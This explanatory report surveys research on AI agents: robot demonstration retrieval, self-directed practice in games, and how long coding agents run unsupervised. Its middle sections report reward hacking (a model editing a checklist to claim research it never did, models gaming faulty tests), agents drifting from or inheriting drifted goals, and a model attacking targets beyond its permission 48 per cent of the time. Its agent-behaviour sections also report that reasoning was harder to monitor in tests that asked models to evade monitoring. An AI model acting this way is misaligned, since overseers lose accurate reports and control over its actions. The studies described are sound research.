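DeepMind is trying to reduce the need for real recordings by using its general multimodal model, Gemini 4 Argon, to help train a model that controls robots. Gemini 4 Argon creates simulated copies of real scenes from camera images and generates thousands of practice runs. It also analyzes videos of failed attempts, suggests what went wrong and tests improvements.

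### When retrieved demonstrations help

*When Does Retrieval Help?* (Liu, Köster et al., October 2026), an academic study, includes some of the controls that the company trials lack. It tests RICL, a method that trains a vision-language-action model to use demonstrations in its input. Unlike GEN-1.5, the model therefore practises learning from demonstrations before the test.

The robot has a library of demonstrations and chooses from it as it works. At each step, the system measures how much the current camera image differs from each stored one:

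distance = ‖f(current image) − f(stored image)‖

Here f is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and the bars stand for the distance between two such lists. The system adds the four closest frames to the model's input, along with the movement the expert made in each.

Liu and colleagues compared this with three other ways of choosing frames. They tested each method with a simulated arm on 25 tasks, with ten starting scenes per task, for a total of 250 attempts per method. The library held 20 demonstrations of each task. The last two columns show the share of chosen frames that came from the right task, first when the researchers used images from an expert's successful attempt and then when they used images from the robot's own attempts. All figures are percentages.

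| Basis for choosing | Success | Right task, expert's attempt | Right task, robot's attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 40.0 | 87.2 | 51.8 |
| Image and the robot's position | 36.8 | 87.9 | 48.9 |
| The robot model's own features | 40.4 | 83.1 | 38.7 |
| Random choice | 26.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Randomly chosen demonstrations nearly always came from the wrong task, yet the robot succeeded 26 per cent of the time with them. The model also had a written instruction, which may have been enough for the easier tasks. Choosing relevant demonstrations added 11 to 14 percentage points, so most of the successes might have happened without them. But after accounting for differences between tasks, only the method based on the model's own features reliably beat random choice, and its true advantage could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 points. All four conditions included demonstrations, so the study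 can't show how irrelevant ones affected the robot's performance, if at all.

The last two columns help explain why relevant demonstrations didn't add more. When the robot makes a mistake, it can end up in a position that no expert was ever in. The closest frame in the library is then more likely to come from another task, so the robot may not get the right demonstration when it most needs help.

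Demonstrations of another task aren't always harmful. In one successful attempt to put milk in a basket, the robot first drew mainly on demonstrations with soup and tomato sauce, which involve much the same movements, and later on those with milk. But the system also confused putting a bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet with putting it on top of the cabinet, because the scenes look alike. Liu and colleagues conclude that a demonstration is useful if its movements suit the current goal, which similar images don't guarantee. This is a particular problem for an autonomous robot because, unlike with GEN-1.5, no operator picks the right recording.

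The study was small and ran in simulation, so its success rates can't be compared directly with GEN-1.5's 59 per cent. Outside researchers have also tested earlier models on real robots. For *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and scenes and compared pairs of models without knowing which was which. They ran more than 600 comparisons on the same type of robot arm. Developers had no control over the tasks, but the method is better suited to ranking models than to measuring each one's reliability. *RoboArena* predates GEN-1.5, π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2, whose success rates here all come from their developers' trials.

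### New objects, new bodies and new tasks

The evidence is strongest for transfer to new objects and surroundings. RT-2's developers measured it in a large set of trials and compared versions trained with and without web data, so their results help explain the transfer as well as measure it. Later models show the same ability. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions far better than its predecessors. After ten gradient steps on demonstrations of opening a jar, GEN-1.5 could also open cups and bottles it had not seen before. Web images and recordings from many homes cover so many objects that a new one usually resembles something in the training data.

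The evidence for transfer to new bodies is good when the robot appears in the training data, as the UR5e arms did, or when developers can collect a couple of hundred examples. The evidence is much weaker for a robot with no data. The two robots in the On-Device 2 results started at 6.7 and 24.4 per cent.

The evidence is weakest for new tasks, partly because it is hard to establish that a task is new. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset. These looked quite different from what the robot did with the sweet potato, but the task was not completely unfamiliar. OpenMOSS reports that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at difficult tasks from its training, and mostly 60 to 80 per cent of the time at new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. GEN-1.5's tasks took seconds, and the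 robot using the air fryer needed a coach before it could do so reliably. When Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, it invited them to upload their own data and fine-tune the models for their own robots.

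## Experiments on which goals a system pursues

People chose the goals in nearly all the tests described so far, even when the system had to work out the details. Other experiments help show whether learning quickly and perceiving more also change which goals a system pursues, or only give it new ways to reach the goals people set.

Some systems in these experiments choose their own tasks, but those tasks serve a purpose that people specified. Others stray from their assigned goal because training left it ambiguous, because the score measured it badly, or because earlier text in the model's input directed it toward a different one. None of these experiments shows a system adopting a lasting purpose of its own.

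### Where a goal can come from

Suppose the owner of a tea shop puts an AI agent in charge of her stock. Its goals could arise in four ways:

- The user states the goal. The owner tells the agent to keep 20 boxes of every tea on the shelves.
- The agent infers the goal from its surroundings. The owner only asks it to sort out the stockroom, and it sees labelled shelves with the wrong boxes on them.
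- The agent chooses a subgoal as a means to another goal. It needs an account with a supplier to order tea, so it opens one.
- The agent sets a goal for itself. With the stock in order, it starts redesigning the shop's website, which nobody requested.

A camera helps the agent infer goals by letting it see the shelves. Learning from experience helps it find subgoals that work, such as ordering from the supplier that delivers on time. To fulfill one request, an agent with both abilities can pursue many goals that its user never stated. The players of ARC-AGI-3 did this when they inferred what counted as winning.

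An observer may find it hard to tell a subgoal from a self-set goal. An agent that opens ten supplier accounts for a shop may be preparing to order tea, or it may have made opening accounts a goal of its own. Experimenters can check by making the accounts useless, for example by having the shop stop selling tea, and watching whether the agent keeps opening them.

### Voyager's choice of tasks

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, presented an early agent that chose its own tasks. It played Minecraft, a game with no fixed ending in which players gather materials and make things from them. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop:

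1. GPT-4 reads a text description of the player's situation, including its possessions, its health and the blocks nearby, and a list of past successes and failures. It then proposes a task that is new but not too hard. In a desert, it might propose gathering cactus before looking for iron.
2. GPT-4 writes a program to do the task, runs it, and revises it in response to error messages and feedback from the game.
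3. Another instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If so, the program goes into a library for later use. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Within 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as other language-model agents. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with random tasks, the number of items fell by 93 per cent, since many tasks are too hard until the player has done others. Removing the judge cut the number by 73 per cent. In a new world, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts at four unfamiliar tasks. The library mainly saved time, since a version without it still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but needed more rounds.

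Voyager's overall goal came from a line in the researchers' prompt: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible." GPT-4 chose tasks to pursue that goal, so the tasks were subgoals. Voyager could not see, and its weights never changed, which shows that an agent can choose its own tasks without vision and without any meta-training beyond what GPT-4 had picked up from text. Its choices were limited by GPT-4's knowledge of the game. For example, it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in Minecraft.

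### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team built a game-playing agent that can practise on tasks another model proposes (*SIMA 2*, 2025). The only information the agent receives from the game is video of the screen, and it acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can talk with the user and reason in writing before it acts. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house. It can also follow a sketch drawn on the screen.

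The team built SIMA 2 by training Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller multimodal models, on recordings of people playing games, then using reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training games and simulations, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and performed nearly as well as experienced human players, although it remained weaker at combat and at gathering resources.

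Two of the test games, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA, were not used in training. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each. In Minecraft, it managed 26 of 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 managed two. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games completed about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team warns against comparing these figures too closely with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

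SIMA 1 could also see the screen, so sight alone doesn't explain the improvement. Gemini's general knowledge probably helped a lot, especially in Minecraft, which people have written about at length. ASKA is a better test of transfer because it came out only in 2024.

### How SIMA 2 practises

SIMA 2 can improve at a new game without recordings of human players. It does so with the help of two other Gemini models:

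1. A task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A scorer watches the video and rates the attempt from 0 to 100, with credit for finishing the task and for avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the new version begins the next round. The task setter can use the results to concentrate on weak skills.

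The team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same scorer was used to guide the training and to measure these results, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what gets high scores from it. The team had checked the scorer against human preferences on only a small set of recordings.

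A trial of the full loop gives better evidence, because it ended with progress in the game itself. After SIMA 2 had practised on the task setter's instructions, people guided it through the early stages of ASKA. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than it had before the practice. SIMA 2 also practised in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates worlds to explore. This improved its scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised.

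Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), calls this "self-directed play", but people chose its purpose. The three models together chose only the exercises, and SIMA 2 itself only received instructions. The researchers picked the game, wrote the scorer's criteria, and told the task setter to concentrate on skills that advance the game, such as crafting and building. They could redirect the practice by editing the task setter's prompt.

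A person who sets only a broad purpose still gives up some control, because nobody reviews each task. This hardly matters in a game, but on a company's network, a task setter told to "improve security" might propose attacking a supplier's computers, which the company would not have approved.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that ran right earned the same reward as one that looked for the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally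 ignored the coin.

Counting coins can hide this problem, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. If τ is the agent's path through the test level, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average over such paths,

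p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over agents with many possible goals, and p_device(τ) is its probability averaged over fixed patterns of behaviour with no goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

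In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and in the test levels it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

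The CoinRun agent's behaviour, however, was more complicated than the pursuit of one clear but mistaken goal. The part of the agent that estimated future reward gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent, whose moves were chosen by a separate part, ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The agent may have ignored the coin because training never required it to recognise one.

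More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the last fifth of each level. Further learning can also help. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without information about rewards, and turned back for a coin where the standard agent got stuck. Trinh and Nguyen let their agent ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after making a mistake.

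All these agents played from images, so the experiments can't show whether sight makes an agent more or less likely to learn the wrong goal. In one maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Seeing colour gave it an extra feature to mistake for the goal, but an agent that couldn't see colour could never learn a goal that depended on colour.

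### Learning to raise the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A model can do this within a single conversation, with its weights unchanged. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had two copies of the same model improve 23 college application essays. One copy acted as judge, giving scores and advice, and the other rewrote each essay five times. Three people then rated each version using the same criteria.

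With GPT-3.5, the human ratings fell for the final version, while the judge's scores rose well above them. But a third copy of the model, which wasn't given the conversation, produced scores close to the human ratings. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer were given different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same history converge on the same mistakes. SIMA 2 and its scorer are both Gemini models, so they may also share some mistakes.

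Pan and colleagues also describe separate 2024 research in which a model kept rewriting tweets to make them more engaging, which also made them more toxic. The model was still pursuing its assigned goal, but doing so harmed something the instruction had left out.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly what learning adds. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to claim research it hadn't done. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect in writing and try again, it did so in 2 per cent of its series of attempts. With other models, being able to reflect raised the rate from just above 0 to as much as 97 per cent.

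The model couldn't earn the reward honestly in this task, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would cheat if it could also succeed honestly. It does show that a model's behaviour on a first attempt can poorly predict its behaviour after several. This matters for methods such as LaMer, which train a model to use early attempts to raise its later scores. If the score has a loophole, such training would presumably make the model better at finding it.

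More capable models cheated more on the checklist, while GPT-4 showed less reward hacking than GPT-3.5 on the essays. These results are compatible because a better model judges essays better but is also better at finding a loophole when one exists. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect tests of their computer programs. Even the newest models in that study made many changes that satisfied the faulty tests at the expense of correct code. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

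### Drifting from an assigned goal

Long jobs give an agent more chances to lose sight of its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Emails and news articles then pressed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ever instructing it to change. The researchers measured drift through the agent's purchases as

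drift = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when there was no pressure, and φ_e is the share when there was. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift was 0.2. An increase counted as zero.

With a simple statement of the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's only goal greatly reduced drift, but wasn't enough to prevent it in a second experiment, where the agent had to make money as a means of reducing emissions later, then switch to reducing them. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that counted as drift in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept some high-emission stocks it should have sold. As with the keys and chests,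 the agents that drifted kept pursuing a means after it was no longer needed.

Arike and colleagues tested whether length alone caused the drift by replacing the money-making phase with one long, meaningless message. The agents then drifted much less in nearly every case. When they kept the phase but replaced the agents' replies with nonsense, the agents increasingly failed to return to the task. The models seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier replies. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

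*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested the next generation of models in a revised version of the simulation and found that they resisted the emails and news articles almost completely. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with that agent's record in their input, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version, which also involved a change of goal.

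This is a downside of in-context learning. A model that can learn a task from examples can also learn bad behavior from them, and a weaker agent's record is in effect a set of examples. Agents that share notes or take over each other's work could pass on mistakes this way. Menon and colleagues also found that a simple test of obedience was a poor predictor of which models would inherit drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than most of the other models, yet it still inherited drift.

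Some of the drift may reflect confusion rather than a changed goal. Several models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they already held. GPT-5 mini stopped drifting when the researchers explicitly told it that existing holdings were part of the budget. OpenAI reports a related problem in its earlier models, which sometimes treated a user's message during a job as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says GPT-6 Astra handles such messages better.

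Drift is not always bad. Menon and colleagues also tested models in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first. Deaths of critically ill patients and messages from the hospital's administration pressured the models to drift. A model that departed from its instructions would have scored badly, but many people would prefer its decisions.

### Whether training can create an inner goal

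The CoinRun agent could have followed a rule as simple as "run right". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a more serious possibility, that training might produce a network that searches for plans and judges them by its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. If the network's objective agreed with the developers' objective in training, nobody would notice the difference until the two favoured different actions.

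Meta-learning research supports part of this hypothesis. The experiments with ideal Bayesian agents showed that training can produce a network with its own learning algorithm. But those networks did what training had rewarded, so they are not evidence of an inner objective that differs from the training objective.

*Institutional AI* (2026) gives reasons to expect inner search in capable systems. A short search procedure can replace an enormous table of memorised responses, and training tends to favour compact solutions. Tasks that require planning also reward networks that can search. These arguments make planning likely, but they are less informative about the network's goals, since a language model could learn to plan well for whatever goal its prompt contains.

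Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as speculative and accept that the concern would disappear if inner optimisers were very unlikely to arise. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent can pursue a wrong goal without any inner search, and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They add that an inner optimiser with the right objective could still pursue it by undesirable means. The two parts of their CoinRun agent disagreed, which is a further reason to doubt that training always produces one coherent objective, although a small game-playing network may be a poor guide to large language models.

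Behaviour alone is unlikely to show which goals a system pursues. Stronger evidence would come from finding an objective inside a network, changing it, and seeing the network's plans change to match. Demircan and colleagues did part of this when they switched off a reward signal in Llama and its play got worse, but the prompt had told the model to maximise reward.

### Impossible tasks and authorised limits

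An agent can do harm without a goal of its own if it oversteps the limits of an assigned task. OpenAI built a test for this after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

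These figures concern the means a model uses and the permission it has, so they don't show that Sol adopted a new goal. A model may break into a second computer because its assigned task looks impossible otherwise.

Astra is also better at hacking. It completed 42.4 per cent of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 30.3 per cent for Sol. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily overreach more. But OpenAI also changed Astra's alignment training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. And even if a model never overreached in 100 trials, its true rate of overreach could be as high as about 3 per cent.

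OpenAI's other tests gave similar results. Its coding tool, Codex, can use an automatic reviewer that blocks risky actions. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer's refusals, even when doing so would have been easy and was the only way to complete the task. On computer-use tasks that OpenAI had selected to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's failure rate was 2.4 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for Sol and 9.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

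OpenAI designed and ran all these tests itself. In tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes it harder to check whether Astra stays within its limits generally or only when it recognises a test.

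## Observation of systems in use

OpenAI's tests, like the other experiments so far, placed systems in situations that researchers had designed. Records of ordinary use can show how much freedom people give an agent and when they take it back. But models, users and software all change at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in the figures.

### How long Claude Code works without stopping

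Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large study of this kind, uses two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is its public API, which thousands of customers use to connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, single actions such as running a program or sending a message, but could not reliably link them into complete jobs. Claude, rather than a person, classified the records to protect users' privacy.

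Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

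Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from a period ending in April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This measures how much people use Claude Code, not how long it works unattended. Other companies have begun taking similar measurements. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* groups coding agents by turn length and human involvement, and also focuses on the longest turns.

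### How supervision changes with experience

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can let it run without these approvals, and they can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic compared people who had used the tool for different lengths of time.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

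For auto-approval, "new" means fewer than 50 sessions and "experienced" means about 750. Anthropic explains the two increases by saying that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. On Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, these users are moving from approver towards observer, although they intervene more than a pure observer would.

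Mitchell and colleagues' "approval fatigue" could also explain why people switch the approvals off. It explains less well why the same people interrupt more often, since someone who has stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who dislike letting an agent run may give up long before their 750th session. The remaining users would then switch approvals off more often on average, even if nobody changed their habits.

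Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, and because it needed a password or other access in 12 per cent. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification, so the length of a turn depends partly on its developers' decision.

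On the public API, 87 per cent of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in highly complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be higher. If such actions were spread randomly across calls, a job of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), though they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and agents that make many calls weigh more in the sample, so a coding agent that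 edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as an agent that issues one refund.

The emphasis on software also makes these data less useful for studying multimodal abilities. A coding agent works mainly with text files and typed commands, so the growth in its longest turns is weak evidence of how much freedom people would give an agent that depends on sight.

### Whether models could handle more freedom

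Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If turn length depended only on what models can do, Anthropic would expect it to jump with each release. It infers that other factors also mattered, such as growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements, and that existing models could already have worked for longer.

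Smooth growth suggests that capability was not the only cause. It is weaker evidence of unused capability, because product improvements can also raise what an agent can do. A better harness, for example, would let the same model work for longer even if no one had held it back before.

The second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The higher success rate is evidence against the idea that users were intervening less because they had become careless. But they would also intervene less if each model were better than the last and they gave it only as much freedom as its abilities justified. To find an overhang, researchers would need to let an agent run with fewer approvals on a random half of comparable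 jobs, then compare the results and the damage.

Running time is also a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A model finishes the same work in a shorter turn if it is faster or divides the work among several copies of itself. If an agent waits 40 minutes for a slow program, the wait counts towards the length of its turn. In 17 per cent of interruptions, the user's reason was that Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

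Commenters on the forum Hacker News also objected that the most extreme turns are a poor guide to how people generally use agents. Another objection was that a session's length can't show whether the agent stayed within its permissions. The commenter who raised it proposed measuring the share of an agent's actions that fall within the authority it was explicitly given. That measure would be more useful for judging permission, but someone would first have to write down what each agent may do.

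### Why a time horizon is not a running time

Anthropic compares its 99.9th-percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

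If a programmer needs five hours to repair a billing system and an agent does it in 40 minutes, METR would count this as a five-hour task, while Anthropic would record a 40-minute turn. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent could finish a task close to a five-hour horizon in a 42-minute turn. The gap between the 42-minute turn and the five-hour horizon is therefore not evidence of an overhang.

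A horizon also describes success half the time, which is too unreliable for most unsupervised work. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and with the slope it assumed in its 2025 comparison of different kinds of work, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^0.85)

where t is how long the task takes a person and h is the model's horizon. With a horizon of 40 hours, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 8 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 11 minutes. The last figure stretches the curve a long way. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

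Success is uneven even on tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could safely leave the agent alone with tasks known to be in the first group, but can't identify those tasks from the horizon.

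### METR's latest estimates

Estimates have risen quickly and become much less precise.

| Model | Estimated horizon on software tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on the scoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | about one working week |

The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR staff often had to guess how long the longest tasks take, and that the best models were close to solving everything in the collection. METR later added a warning that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

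The range for GPT-5.6 Sol has a different cause. METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating in its evaluation, which OpenAI had the right to review and approve before publication. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants work done unsupervised.

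In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

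Independent checks support the trend more than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if these time estimates were all too high or all too low, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

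The same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same holds for desktop tasks, part of the rapid progress in computer use since METR's two-minute estimate came in a range where longer tasks are barely harder than short ones.

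### Benchmark tasks and office work

METR's software tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. The human times come from skilled people who were unfamiliar with the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who knew the project might need less. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

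The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it sets for an employee.

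OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these with horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete with 80 per cent success, which he derives from METR's trend and an index of benchmark scores. For the same models, the derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's estimate and 41 times Google's. He puts the longest horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours and calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate. This implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

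METR's own findings on messy work suggest a gap in this direction. Its size is less certain, because one side of the comparison is an extrapolation and the other depends on which jobs employees chose to give the models. Naam also considers the objection that some of those jobs may have been impossible. Even so, the comparison weakens the case for a large overhang. If a model reliably completes only short pieces of a company's real work, employees have good reason to keep checking on it.

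### Notes that outlast the job

The experienced users in Anthropic's study had learned how to work with Claude. But Claude's weights normally don't change during a session, so only its notes carry over to the next one.

Suppose an agent spends an hour finding out that a company's tests fail unless someone starts a database first. If it writes this down, it can start the database straight away in the next session.

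The agent may still fail to find the right note among thousands, and a note can become outdated. If the company replaces the database, the agent may keep following the old instruction until somebody notices.

The weights of a few products change after release. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, updates its Tab autocomplete model using data from many users. Every user then gets the same new version, so this method can improve the model's general skills but is an inefficient way to teach it what one customer wants.

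### Sutton's case for continual learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers all this inadequate. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver predicted a generation of agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, and they explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

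Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, not least because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation. No training set can cover the friction in a particular robot's motors or what a particular colleague is thinking, so an agent has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part of the world it is in. Sutton objects that today's language models stop adjusting once released, since "the weights never change".

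The interviewers replied that assistants already store memories about their users and learn from context. On this view, the weights hold the skills that everyone needs, and notes hold what is specific to one person or job. Javed accepted that some learning can happen in context but insisted that the weights must be able to change too. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk at first, but can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. It seems unlikely that they could relearn this by reading a note.

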